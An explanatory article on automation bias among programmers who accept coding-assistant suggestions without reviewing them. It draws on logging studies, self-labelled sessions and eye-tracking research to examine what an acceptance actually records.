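# Automation bias and unreviewed acceptance of coding assistant suggestions

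## What a logged acceptance records, and what automation bias is

A coding assistant is a program that uses a large language model to write or change code for a programmer. Examples include GitHub Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A suggestion is anything the assistant offers or writes, from the rest of one line to an edit across many files. The tool logs whether the programmer keeps each suggestion. Companies use the resulting acceptance rate (accepted suggestions divided by suggestions shown) as a rough measure of how useful an assistant is. Some assistant developers also train their models on the individual decisions, so that the models produce more of the kind of code that programmers accepted.

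Training of this sort assumes that somebody looked at the code and approved of it each time a suggestion was accepted. Psychologists have reason to doubt this, because since the 1990s they have documented automation bias in pilots and plant operators, which is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. The more programmers do the same, the weaker their acceptances are as evidence about code.

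### From grey text to a log entry

Inline suggestions are the simplest case. When the programmer pauses, the tool sends part of the code written so far to the model and displays the model's continuation at the cursor in dimmed grey text, known as ghost text. According to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, pressing Tab inserts the text, pressing Escape dismisses it, and other commands accept only the next word or line. Most people who don't want a suggestion probably keep typing instead of pressing Escape. Microsoft's instruction for its other editor, Visual Studio, is "To reject the suggestion, continue typing."

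*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes the four types of event that Copilot logged as of August 2022. Copilot showed a suggestion, or the programmer browsed up to three alternatives, accepted a suggestion, or rejected it by pressing Escape or typing something different. Each entry held the time since the session began, the type of event, and some features of the suggestion and of the prompt (the code that the tool had sent to the model).

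As Mozannar and colleagues point out, programmers read, doubt and test suggestions between logged events, so the log doesn't record that activity. The timestamps give only an upper limit on how long a programmer spent reading a suggestion before accepting it. If a suggestion appeared 412.0 seconds into a session and the programmer accepted it at 413.1, they had at most 1.1 seconds to read it first. A long gap is harder to interpret, because the programmer could have spent it reading or looking away.

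Some behaviour counts as neither acceptance nor rejection under the 2022 definitions. The Copilot extension can keep a suggestion on screen while the programmer types the same characters by hand (VS Code, 2025). Someone who types out the whole line this way has agreed with the suggestion, but they never pressed Tab and their typing never differed from it.

### One Tab press, four histories

Suppose a programmer is writing a function that averages a list of measurements, and a coding assistant suggests `return sum(values) / len(values)`. The line works unless the list is empty, in which case it divides by zero and crashes the program. At 413.1 seconds the programmer presses Tab to accept the suggestion.

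Perhaps the developer read the line, considered the case of an empty list, remembered that an earlier step filters empty lists out, and accepted the suggestion. People who treat an acceptance as an endorsement have this kind of review in mind.

Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion in order to check it later, which is called deferred verification. Mozannar and colleagues counted 61 such moments in the sessions of 21 programmers and give two reasons for them. Suggestions appear as ghost text in a single colour, and some people want to read code with the editor's normal highlighting. Also, Copilot often offered code one line at a time, and a line may make no sense until the rest arrives. In their example, Copilot was writing a class for logistic regression, a standard statistical model, and one line called a method, `cost()`, that did not exist yet, so nobody could have judged the line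 when it appeared.

A programmer might also accept a suggestion as a draft to rewrite. For example, one who needs a weighted average might press Tab on this line, knowing it is wrong for their purpose, because they find it quicker to edit than to type a new one.

The developer may also have accepted the suggestion without reading it, because they were thinking about the next function, the last several suggestions had been fine, and their finger was already on Tab.

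In all four cases the log holds the same entry: 413.1 seconds, accepted, with the same features of the same prompt and suggestion. The cases differ in scrutiny, meaning checking that could reveal whether this particular suggestion is wrong. An unreviewed acceptance is one with no scrutiny beforehand, whether or not scrutiny follows. The unread line and the deferred one both count, and so does the draft if the programmer only glanced at its general shape, since such a glance would miss the empty list. Data about what happened afterwards shows part of the difference. Retention, which is whether accepted code is still in the file after a set time, would tend to expose the draft. It would not distinguish the endorsed line from the unread one, because an unread line that happens to work stays in the file.

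### Acceptance when an agent does the writing

A coding agent plans, edits files and runs commands by itself while a person oversees it. With these agents, an acceptance can be one of several quite different acts.

One kind of acceptance is keeping a finished edit. According to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, edits awaiting a decision are already saved to disk, so a programmer who runs the tests is running the agent's version. GitHub (2025) renamed the buttons for reviewing Copilot's edits "Keep" and "Undo" for roughly this reason. Pressing Keep leaves the code unchanged and clears the pending-review mark for a single change, a file or everything at once. Staging a change, the step before committing it to the project's history, automatically counts as Keep. One older setup, which VS Code will remove in February 2027, can even keep edits after a countdown, so an acceptance can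 exist without anyone having decided to accept the edit. Code can also enter a project with no acceptance on record. On a forum for Google's Antigravity, an editor built around agents, the user ivan_terrible observed in *Purpose of accept/reject in editor view* that the agent's changes end up in a commit even if nobody has accepted them.

The programmer may also be approving an action before it happens. Anthropic explains that in Manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Interactive sessions now start in auto mode by default, in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews the actions. Logs can separate human approvals from automatic ones. Vaughan's *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026) reports that Codex records each decision as approved, denied or aborted, and whether it came from a configuration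 setting or the user. Spencer Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, lists a similar field for Claude Code. Anthropic's *Monitoring* documents a more detailed one for Cowork, its agent for general office work, which also records the time of each decision. Anyone who trains on approvals should at least discard those that came from a setting. The remaining approvals are human key presses with the same four possible histories, and occasionally a fifth. Claude Code users press Shift+Tab to switch permission modes, but the same keys approve a plan if one is awaiting approval, so a user may approve it by accident.

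How people respond depends a lot on what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex. That may well be right, but the figure can't establish it because, as the company acknowledges, most prompts are for safe, routine commands. If 97% of commands were harmless, a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 97% of them. The plan figure is ambiguous too, since users refuse a plan by choosing to keep planning, and someone who does that may like most of the plan. Both numbers also come from a post that promotes auto mode as the replacement for manual prompts.

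### Automation bias and complacency

The terms for careless approval come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and notes that people can favour its output even when other information contradicts it. *Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka's report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, divides the resulting mistakes into two types. People make a commission error when they follow an automated directive without verifying it, or despite contrary evidence. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid didn't detect it.

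Spinellis gives programming examples of both kinds of error in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*. A programmer who accepts a new routine that duplicates one already in the project makes a commission error. A programmer who doesn't notice that the assistant left out an error handler or a test makes an omission error. Omission errors are especially hard to find in a log, because it records the acceptance of the code the assistant wrote but not the missing handler or test.

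Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), notes that researchers had usually treated automation bias separately from the related idea of complacency, and proposes one model for both. Complacency is a failure of monitoring that arises when a person's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A developer who sets an agent running and then answers email for half an hour without looking at its output is complacent in this sense. Automation bias is more visible in decisions, such as adopting the agent's fix even though a test is still failing.

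One of Skitka's experiments shows how strong automation bias can be. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, following a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the other instruments were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one person followed none. Excessive trust doesn't seem to explain this, because the students guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the real figure was 94%.

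The participants were undergraduates using a simulator, so the size of the effect can't be applied directly to professional programmers. The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about 6 on the other 12.

### When not checking is reasonable

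Relying on an imperfect aid can therefore be a good policy even though it produces errors that a careful person would have caught. A small calculation makes clear when. Let *p* be the chance that a suggestion is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal it, *L* the time lost if the error surfaces later instead of now, and *c* the time that the check takes. Checking first pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

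For illustration, suppose a suggestion is wrong 5% of the time and a check catches 80% of errors. If the suggestion is the wording of a debugging message, a mistake might take two minutes to fix later. The check then saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 120 = 4.8 seconds on average, so if careful reading takes ten seconds, the programmer is better off accepting the suggestion unchecked. If the suggestion calculates customers' refunds, a mistake might take five hours to fix. The same check then saves 720 seconds on average, which is worth a minute of reading.

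A programmer who skips both checks has made two unreviewed acceptances, but only the refund one looks like automation bias. In practice, people don't work out *p* and *L* for each line. They rely on a feeling that the assistant is usually right, and a habit formed on debugging messages can carry over to refunds unnoticed. Deferring a check can be sensible by the same reasoning, since reading six related lines together often takes less time than judging each one alone. VS Code's documentation advises running the relevant tests before relying on an accepted suggestion, which puts part of the checking after the Tab press.

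Automation bias can also occur when the programmer did review the suggestion. Someone may read the averaging line, worry about the empty list, and then decide that the assistant probably knows better. Neither category contains the other, so a count of unreviewed acceptances should not be treated as a count of biased ones.

Checking is harder for programmers than for Skitka's students, who could find the truth by glancing at a gauge. Spinellis argues that judging an assistant's code requires a better understanding of the system than writing code without an assistant, and that models produce code that looks plausible even when it is faulty. So *c* goes up and *d* goes down, and both changes make a quick check less worthwhile, even when an undetected error would be serious.

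### Why the difference matters for training

A developer who trains a model on acceptances is using implicit feedback, which is a judgement inferred from what users do rather than from ratings they give. The developer infers that the programmer preferred this code to the alternatives, such as another suggestion or their own typing. That inference is fair when the programmer read and endorsed the line, and at most half true when they accepted it as a draft. It has no basis when they didn't read the line, even if not reading it was reasonable. A programmer who accepts a debugging message unread to save five seconds makes a good decision about their time but forms no opinion of the message.

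The same problem affects rejections. Mozannar and colleagues found that programmers who were busy writing new code commonly rejected suggestions by typing on, without stopping to verify them. If each acceptance counts as 1 and each rejection as 0, a suggestion that the programmer studied and found wrong gets the same 0 as a correct one that appeared while they were in the middle of a word.

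## Sessions labelled by the programmers themselves

A programmer who presses Tab to accept a suggestion remembers things about it, at least for a few minutes, that the log doesn't record. Mozannar and colleagues therefore recorded the screens of 21 programmers working with Copilot and, as soon as each one finished, asked them to watch the recording and label what they had been doing between logged events. Later researchers have reused both the labels and the data, so this is in effect the founding study of the method. The paper came out in 2024 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, but the sessions used the Copilot of August 2022, which did not edit files or run commands by itself.

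### How the labelling worked

The participants were engineers, researchers and graduate interns from the researchers' own company, and 11 of the 21 had never used Copilot. Each person got one of eight tasks, such as implementing logistic regression, writing tests for a function or adding features to an existing class. The researchers chose tasks that fit into 20 minutes, partly so that people would still remember their thoughts when they labelled their sessions. The instructions appeared as images, so participants could not paste them into the editor as a prompt. The average session took just over 12 minutes.

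A labelling tool then cut the recording at every logged event and played each clip in a loop until the participant picked one of 12 activities for it. Some clips ran from when a suggestion appeared to when the programmer accepted or rejected it, and the others covered the time until the next suggestion. Participants labelled 149 clips each on average, at roughly five seconds per clip. They pressed "I don't know" for another 353 clips in total, mostly because the video was unclear, and the researchers left those out.

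It makes sense to ask programmers to label their own sessions because an observer can't see most of what they are thinking about. The screen stays still whether a programmer is studying a suggested line or planning the next function.

One label covers thinking about and verifying a suggestion, whether before or after accepting it. Another, "Deferring Thought For Later", covers deferred verification. None of the 12 activities describes accepting a suggestion unread with no plan to come back to it. The closest, "Not Thinking", was meant for people away from the keyboard and took up 0.01% of the time. Participants could type their own labels, but they did so only three times, and never for this. Deferred acceptances can therefore be counted from the study's data, but careless ones can't, because any that occurred were recorded under other labels.

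### Where the time went

The table shows how Mozannar and colleagues' participants divided their time. The last column gives the share of suggestions they accepted out of those on screen during each activity.

| Activity | Share of session | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking about or verifying a suggestion | 22.4% | 80% |
| Writing new functionality | 14.1% | 7% |
| Editing the last accepted suggestion | 11.9% | 3% |
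| Writing a prompt | 11.6% | 11% |
| Debugging or testing | 11.3% | 23% |
| Thinking about new code to write | 10.9% | 12% |
| Looking up documentation | 7.5% | 0% |
| Editing their own code | 4.3% | 7% |
| Waiting for a suggestion | 4.2% | 10% |
| Deferring thought for later | 1.4% | 98% |
| Writing documentation | 0.5% | 40% |
| Not thinking | 0.01% | not given |

Verifying Copilot's suggestions took more time than any other activity, averaging 22.4% of the session. Together with editing suggestions they had just accepted, it took up 34.3% of participants' time. Participants varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points in time spent verifying. Verifying was the largest activity for only six of the 21, and one person spent less than a tenth of the session on it. Acceptance rates ranged from 14.3% to 60.7%.

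These totals don't look like automation bias, since people who follow a machine blindly wouldn't spend a fifth of their time checking it. But we can't learn much from them about any single acceptance. Someone can study one suggestion for a minute and accept the next ten without review, and the totals include time spent on suggestions that people later rejected. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a methods paper on studying how developers work with coding agents, advises researchers to report an activity purely as time use when its purpose is unclear, because people look at code for several reasons. The 22.4% comes from the programmers' own labels, which are better evidence of their purpose than a guess from the video. But the label combines thinking about a suggestion with verifying it, so some of that time may have gone to working out what the code did rather than looking for mistakes.

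### Accepting first, checking later

Participants accepted 98% of the suggestions on screen at the 61 moments of deferral, which is almost true by definition because the label describes an acceptance. The researchers expected people to defer on long suggestions but found no such effect. Deferred suggestions averaged 76 characters and those verified first averaged 69, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

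Deferral took up only 1.4% of session time, but roughly one in six accepted suggestions carried the deferral label. The paper doesn't give the share of acceptances, but it can be estimated from the paper's figures. Copilot showed 1,024 suggestions and people accepted 34.0% of them, or about 348. About 60 of those (98% of 61) had that label.

The estimate may be a little too high because it assumes that each deferral label belongs to exactly one suggestion. Some participants seem to have also used the label for the pause after an acceptance, since the paper reports what happened to suggestions that appeared just after a deferral. The estimate may also miss some unreviewed acceptances. People accepted about 25 suggestions while writing prompts, and the labels don't show how carefully they read those. Anyone who was embarrassed to have accepted a line without reading it, and was labelling the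 clip for a researcher from their own company, could also have picked "verifying". One in six is a fair reading of what people admitted to in a 12-minute exercise with a tool that most of them hardly knew, but it isn't an estimate for professional work in general.

Programmers were also more likely to edit a suggestion later if they had deferred verifying it. The probability of a later edit was 0.53 for these suggestions and 0.18 for those verified before acceptance, a statistically significant difference. An edit doesn't prove there was a mistake, since a programmer who accepts the first half of a function will naturally change it once the second half arrives.

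Based on this study's numbers, discarding every acceptance that the programmer went on to edit would probably be a poor way to clean up the training data. If we assume for simplicity that people verified all of the other 288 acceptances first, the filter would discard about 32 deferred acceptances and 52 verified ones, and it would keep 28 deferred ones. Retention has a similar weakness.

### The time that the log misses

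A short delay between a suggestion appearing and the programmer pressing Tab doesn't identify a deferred acceptance in a log, at least for suggestions of about one line. In this study the delay averaged 3.25 seconds for deferred suggestions and 3.96 seconds for suggestions that people verified first. That difference of 0.7 seconds is small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviations were 3.33 and 8.63 seconds.

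Much of the checking happened after programmers accepted a suggestion. In 53.2% of deferrals, they immediately began verifying the code they had just accepted, and spent 22.5 seconds on it on average. Including this time raises the mean time per deferral from 3.25 to 15.21 seconds. The median rises less, from 1.99 to 6.48 seconds, because a few long checks raise the mean.

People also returned to 19% of the suggestions they had already verified. Counting these later checks raises the mean time for this group from 3.96 to 7.03 seconds, which implies that each later check took about 16 seconds on average, four times as long as the original. One likely reason they took longer is that people can run code once it is in the file.

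On average, the deferred suggestions received about twice as much checking as those that programmers verified first, so deferral in this study mostly did not mean neglect. But the checking was uneven. A little over half of the deferred suggestions (53.2%) got about 26 seconds of attention in all, while the rest got about three seconds before the programmer moved on. Programmers may have checked the rest later, for instance by running the finished program, but the 53.2% counts only immediate checks. By the same rough arithmetic as before, about 28 of the 348 acceptances, or 8%, were deferred and not checked straight away.

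Weighting the two groups by their estimated size gives an average of about 8.4 seconds of checking per acceptance. A log would show only the 3.8 seconds before the programmer pressed Tab, so more than half of the checking came after the acceptance that a training process treats as the verdict. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that deferral inflates acceptance rates and recommend measuring retention instead, for instance after ten minutes.

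Mozannar and colleagues tested whether a model could predict the labels from the logs alone, which would let developers get them without asking programmers. They tried this only for clips that end when a suggestion appears. They trained the model on logged features from 20 participants, such as the length of the suggestion and the programmer's previous actions, and had it predict the activities of the twenty-first, repeating this for each participant. It was right 30.8% of the time, compared with 24.9% for always guessing the most common activity. Clips in which the programmer decides on a suggestion are harder still to label from logs, because the log entries for showing a suggestion and for accepting it contain the same prompt and suggestion.

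### Rejections that were not about the code

Programmers accepted 7% of the suggestions that appeared while they were writing new functionality, and 11% of those that appeared while they were writing a prompt. Worse suggestions alone don't explain such low rates. Mozannar and colleagues think that people writing a prompt wanted to use their own words and found Copilot's completions an interruption. Programmers rejected about 209 of the 234 suggestions that appeared during prompt writing, which is nearly a third of the roughly 676 rejections in the whole study.

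The paper's figures also limit how many rejections could have happened while programmers were mainly checking suggestions. Of the 348 acceptances, about 60 were deferred, so at most about 288 carried the verifying label. The paper's table gives an 80% acceptance rate for suggestions being verified, which would mean at most about 72 rejections. Its text gives 70% for what seems to be the same quantity, which would mean at most about 123. At either rate, more than four in five rejections happened while the programmer was doing something else, or during a clip that nobody could label.

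The true share of rejected suggestions that went unread is below four in five, though the study's data don't show how far below. Participants had to choose a typing activity for any clip in which they typed, even if they had first double-checked the suggestion. A programmer who read the grey text, saw that it was wrong and typed the right line would therefore have labelled the clip "writing new functionality". Still, the researchers observed that busy programmers type on without stopping to verify, which suggests that many rejected suggestions went unread.

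The same team later reused the labels in *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) to measure how much the decision to accept a suggestion depends on the programmer's situation. They trained models to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion. With only the logged features, the model was right 61.9% of the time, no better than always guessing "rejected", since people rejected about two-thirds of suggestions. Adding the programmer's activity label raised accuracy to 83.6%. This overstates how much the labels help, because some of them nearly give the answer. A clip labelled "deferring" is an acceptance by definition, and a clip in which the person typed something different is a rejection. The labels still support the paper's modest conclusion that acceptance may not simply be a property of the suggestion and the code around it.

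This paper also tried to predict how long a person would take to decide on a suggestion, using logs from a much larger group of 535 programmers and 168,000 suggestions. The best model explained 13% of the variation, which the team describes as not much better than guessing the median every time. Most of what determines how long someone looks at a line of code is missing from the logs.

### The method on newer assistants

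Copilot's grey text is now a small part of what assistants do, so researchers have adapted the labels. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use the agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, on 33 open issues in projects they had contributed to before. They kept the deferral label and added new ones, such as following the agent's steps while it runs. The researchers labelled the sessions rather than the developers, and when two researchers labelled the same session separately, they agreed almost perfectly.

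Participants followed the agent live for 95% of the responses that changed code. They reviewed the diff, the display of added and removed lines, after 67% of those responses. For the remaining third, they had at most watched the edit being made or read the agent's summary of it. The developers were probably more careful than usual, since they were thinking aloud on a video call with a researcher and most had never used an agent of this kind.

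The study also found that participants preferred to keep imperfect code and ask for corrections rather than reject it. They rejected code only 10% of the time after the agent had generated some, yet 52% of their prompts asking for code changes were requests to refine something the agent had already written. So a developer may read an edit in full and keep it while still considering it wrong. This happens with inline suggestions when a developer accepts one as a draft, and with agents it seems to be a normal way of working.

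Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, also had programmers label their own sessions, but with different labels. They object that Mozannar and colleagues treated each state as a single activity. In their version, which builds on the original labelling tool, a programmer describes each stretch by an intention, an action, a supporting tool and an emotion. "Accepting results from tools" is an action and "To Evaluate Suggestions" is an intention, so programmers can record that they accepted code simply to get it written, which was not possible with the 2022 labels. The labelling is less detailed, however, because participants marked out their own stretches, about 20 in a 25-minute task, and one stretch might contain several acceptances.

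Wu and colleagues collected labels from 76 people, mostly students on software engineering courses, of whom 62 could use any AI assistant they liked and 14 could use none. Among those with AI, the share of stretches spent on reading and comprehension was about 15 percentage points lower, and the share spent running the code was about 10 points higher. People with AI often pasted in the generated code, ran it and moved on if it worked. The researchers put people who rarely or never used AI into the group without it, so some of the difference may come from the people rather than the tool. Even so, less reading doesn't necessarily mean less scrutiny, because running the program is also a check, and for some mistakes it is a better one.

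Outside labellers can cover much more material than programmers labelling themselves. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, using 27 detailed categories and broader headings that included reviewing AI output. But they had to infer the programmers' attention from what happened on the screen. *Towards Decoding Developer Cognition in the Age of AI Assistants* (2025) sets out a plan to combine Mozannar and colleagues' labels with physiological measurements taken during the session, which could provide a check on the self-labels that doesn't rely on memory.

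### Limits of the labels

The 2022 study used short tasks that the researchers set. Nobody had to maintain the code and no customer would run it, so mistakes mattered less and participants may have checked suggestions less than they would at work. But more than half were using Copilot for the first time, and a habit of pressing Tab without looking takes time to form. These two factors could have opposite effects on checking, and a study of 21 people can't show which was stronger. Acceptance rates also varied by task, and in the appendix by Mozannar and colleagues they range from 24% for editing an existing class to 55% for writing tests, though only one person did the test-writing task. Nineteen of the 21 participants wrote Python.

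Memory is another weak point. Participants had to decide what had been on their mind during each of about 150 five-second clips. They did this within minutes and with the video in front of them, which are about the best conditions for recall. But when Wu and colleagues asked 20 of their participants whether the final labels fitted, five were unsure because they had trouble naming their own intentions at some moments. A programmer might not know, for example, whether they were verifying a line or just looking at it. Allowing only one label per clip makes the problem worse. Someone who glanced at a suggestion for one second and thought about the next function for four would label the clip as thinking about new code, and the glance would not be recorded.

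The largest gap is that a verifying label records that somebody tried to check, but not whether the check would have caught a mistake. Wu and colleagues graded the finished work, and of their 62 participants with AI, 32 completed every part of the task but only 10 got every part right. Their design can't show which errors came from AI code that somebody had looked at, but many errors remained after participants had pasted and run the code.

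For example, one of Mozannar and colleagues' participants had to find the two most strongly correlated features in a dataset. Copilot first suggested code that returned the highest values instead of their positions, so the programmer rejected it and reworded the prompt. They then accepted `maxcor = np.where(corr == np.amax(corr))`, which looks right but pairs each feature with itself. It finds the largest number in the table of correlations, and that is the 1 on the diagonal, where each feature is correlated with itself.

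A screenshot of the labelling tool seems to come from the same session. The programmer labelled the time after writing a prompt as 1.86 seconds of verifying a suggestion, 36 seconds of debugging or testing, 13 seconds of verifying again, and 88 seconds of editing the last suggestion. If those clips belong to this line, the programmer missed the mistake when checking the suggestion before pressing Tab, and found it only by running the code. The log would still show an ordinary acceptance, labelled "verifying".

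## Eye tracking and direct observation

Programmers who label their own sessions can report only what they noticed about their own attention and are willing to admit. To get around this, some researchers record where programmers look on the screen, and others sit with them and watch what they do with each suggestion.

### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker, often mounted below the monitor, estimates many times a second where on the screen a person is looking. Software sorts these readings into fixations, when the eye rests on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps between spots. People take in text almost entirely during fixations, which last around 200 to 300 milliseconds. Researchers mark out regions of the screen, such as a function or a single word, then count the fixations on each and add up their durations.

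Eye tracking can show that a programmer accepted ghost text without reviewing it, which an acceptance log can't. Ghost text isn't part of the file yet, so the programmer can't run it and can only check it before pressing Tab by reading it. If their eyes never landed on or near the suggestion, they accepted it unreviewed. The programmer who accepted `return sum(values) / len(values)` after 1.1 seconds had time for about four fixations, enough to look over the line once.

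Looking at code doesn't prove that a programmer checked it, however. They could rest their eyes on `len(values)` for a second while planning the next function, or read it attentively and never consider that the list might be empty. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) warn in *Looks Fine to Me* that signals such as gaze rarely have one clear meaning. With coding agents, programmers also don't always need to look at the code, because they can run the tests before accepting the edit.

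### Less reading in sessions with Copilot

In *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, Al Madi (2022) had 21 computer science students write a text version of the game Minesweeper in Python. Each student spent 20 minutes working with Copilot and 20 minutes with a human partner, typing for half of that time and watching and advising for the other half. The order was random. The eye tracker produced usable recordings for 15 students.

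In the Copilot session, students fixated on each token (a word or symbol of code) 2.10 times on average, for a total of 585 milliseconds. They averaged 2.38 fixations and 696 milliseconds when they typed alongside a partner, and 2.33 fixations and 664 milliseconds when they advised one. Reading time per token was 16% lower with Copilot than when typing and 12% lower than when advising, and both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Al Madi suggests automation bias may be the cause, and also saw some students accept suggestions with little or no inspection.

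The gaze figures are weaker evidence of skipped checks than they look, because they cover all the code in a session, including code that the students typed themselves. The Copilot sessions also produced more code in the same amount of time (19 lines, against 11 for typing and 15 for advising), so the same attention spread over more code leaves less for each token. People also watch their own code appear character by character, while a Tab press inserts a whole line at once, so they might look at inserted code less without checking it any less.

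### More looking when the job is to judge code

Other researchers have recorded gaze while people reviewed or repaired code, and found that participants looked longer at code when they had a reason to worry about it.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, recruited 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations and had each of them review four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of an invented AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some reviewers and not for others, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from that of the code. Reviewers spent longer on labelled passages, but only when the code was complicated. They looked about 15 seconds (60%) longer at one 25-line passage and about 5 seconds (33%) longer at a six-line passage with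 nested conditions. The label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and some reviewers looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to see whether they matched.

The length of the reviewers' saccades didn't change. Khojah and colleagues treat short saccades as a sign of close reading, so they conclude that the label made reviewers spend more time but not read more thoroughly. That seems too strong, because someone who reads a passage twice at the same pace makes saccades of the same length both times but has two chances to notice a mistake. The researchers had put faults in the files but did not score whether reviewers found them, so we can't tell whether the extra time helped.

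Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured both gaze and task results in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*. Their 28 participants, mostly students, had 20 minutes for each of three Java programs containing faulty code from Copilot. The researchers told half the participants where the code came from. Of the 14 who weren't told, 11 didn't realise that a model had written it.

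The informed participants fixed 57.7% of the bugs on average, against 44.6% for the others. They also spent 23% more time in fixations (254 seconds per task against 207) and reported putting in more effort. It's plausible that suspicion made them look harder and that this helped. But there were only 14 people in each group, and several of the differences are statistically weak. For instance, informed participants more often used the editor's tools for tracing code, such as jumping to where a function is defined, but a gap of that size would turn up by chance about 8% of the time.

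The informed group's fix rate also suggests that careful review has limits. These participants knew that a model had written the code and that their job was to repair it, but they left more than 40% of the bugs unfixed. They may have spotted some of those and run out of time.

A third experiment involved no AI code but tested the same link between looking and catching mistakes. Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye for Trust*, gave 37 students six proposed fixes to an open-source Java charting library, and varied the priority and author seniority shown with each fix. Students looked at high-priority fixes for 271 seconds on average, against 236 for low-priority ones, and judged 70% of them correctly, against 63%. The difference in looking time is statistically significant and the difference in accuracy isn't, but an experiment with 222 judgements could easily fail to detect a real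 improvement of seven points. The methods section also mentions a comparison between help from a peer and help from Copilot. A figure caption reports more visual effort with Copilot, but the results section gives no figures for it.

The participants in these three experiments were asked to judge code, whereas Al Madi's students were using suggestions to build a working game. Accepting suggestions during ordinary work is more like what the students did, so the time reviewers spent looking at suspicious code probably overstates the attention a typical suggestion gets.

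### Acceleration and exploration

For *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers use Copilot for 20 to 40 minutes while talking through what they were doing. Fifteen of the programmers were from academia and five from industry, and the tasks were in Python, Rust, Haskell and Java. The researchers started without a hypothesis, tagged what they saw in the recordings, looked for patterns in the tags, and designed new tasks to test those patterns. They identified two modes of working, which they call acceleration and exploration.

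In acceleration, the programmer already knows what to write and uses Copilot to type it faster. One participant typed `client_conn.se` and immediately accepted a completion that called `send_message()`. People in this mode checked suggestions by what the researchers call "pattern matching", a glance to see whether the expected function names or control structures (loops and branches) were there. One described comparing each suggestion with a picture in their head. Participants rejected code just as fast, and one dismissed a 16-line suggestion after four seconds.

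Whether such a glance counts as scrutiny depends on what is wrong with the suggestion. By comparing a line with their plan, programmers can see that the line departs from the plan, but not that the plan itself is wrong. Someone who was about to type `sum(values) / len(values)` would see a perfect match and accept the line, even though it crashes on an empty list. Their acceptance is sincere, but it is mainly evidence that the model predicted what they were going to type.

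When programmers don't know how to proceed, they explore by writing comments as prompts and opening a pane with up to ten alternative suggestions. Barke and colleagues saw much more deliberate checking during exploration. Participants read code line by line, ran it, relied on the editor to report type errors, and looked things up. One participant drawing a histogram accepted a couple of suggestions, then checked the arguments in the plotting library's documentation.

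Accepting a suggestion during exploration does not necessarily mean endorsing it. One participant accepted a 40-line block because it was close enough to modify, and others kept only the outline of a suggestion and deleted the rest. Some checks were less reliable than participants believed. A participant who had never used Python's networking library became confident in a method because it appeared in several of Copilot's suggestions, but one model produced all of them and could have repeated the same mistake in each. Another participant accepted code that opened a file in read-only mode and never worked out why a later attempt to write to the file failed.

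Participants spent a total of 248.6 minutes exploring and 104.7 minutes accelerating. That ratio probably doesn't hold for everyday work, because the researchers chose some tasks for their unfamiliar libraries, and those tasks drew people into exploration. Participants who used the programming language professionally spent more time accelerating, as did those who had used Copilot before. An experienced developer using a familiar assistant on their own project would presumably accelerate more than most of this group, and would make a larger share of their acceptances after a glance.

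### Copilot compared with a human partner

*From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) compared pair programming, in which two people write code together at one computer, to working alone with Copilot. The researchers randomly assigned 19 students at Saarland University to work either in pairs (six pairs) or alone with Copilot (seven students). Everyone had 45 minutes to complete missing functions in a password manager, most of which had to read from or write to a database. The pairs talked to each other, and the researchers asked those working alone to think aloud.

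The researchers divided the recordings into episodes, each beginning when someone needed or offered a piece of knowledge. They classified an episode as ending in "assimilation" if the person understood what they had learned, and in "trust" if they accepted it without fully understanding it, for example by saying "Fine with me". The share of episodes ending in trust was more than twice as high with Copilot as in pairs. Welter and colleagues report that programmers in many Copilot sessions accepted suggestions with minimal scrutiny, assuming that the code would work. In Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025), Sven Apel, whose group ran the experiment, attributes this to a degree of complacency.

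The pairs lost track of about one episode in eight because of unrelated distractions, which almost never happened with Copilot. Assimilation did not differ significantly between the groups, so there is no clear evidence that the students with Copilot understood a smaller share of what came up. These students also read at least some of its output closely. Most were new to the database library and forgot that changes have to be committed (saved permanently) until Copilot included the missing commit in a suggestion for one function. They then realised that the other functions needed one too.

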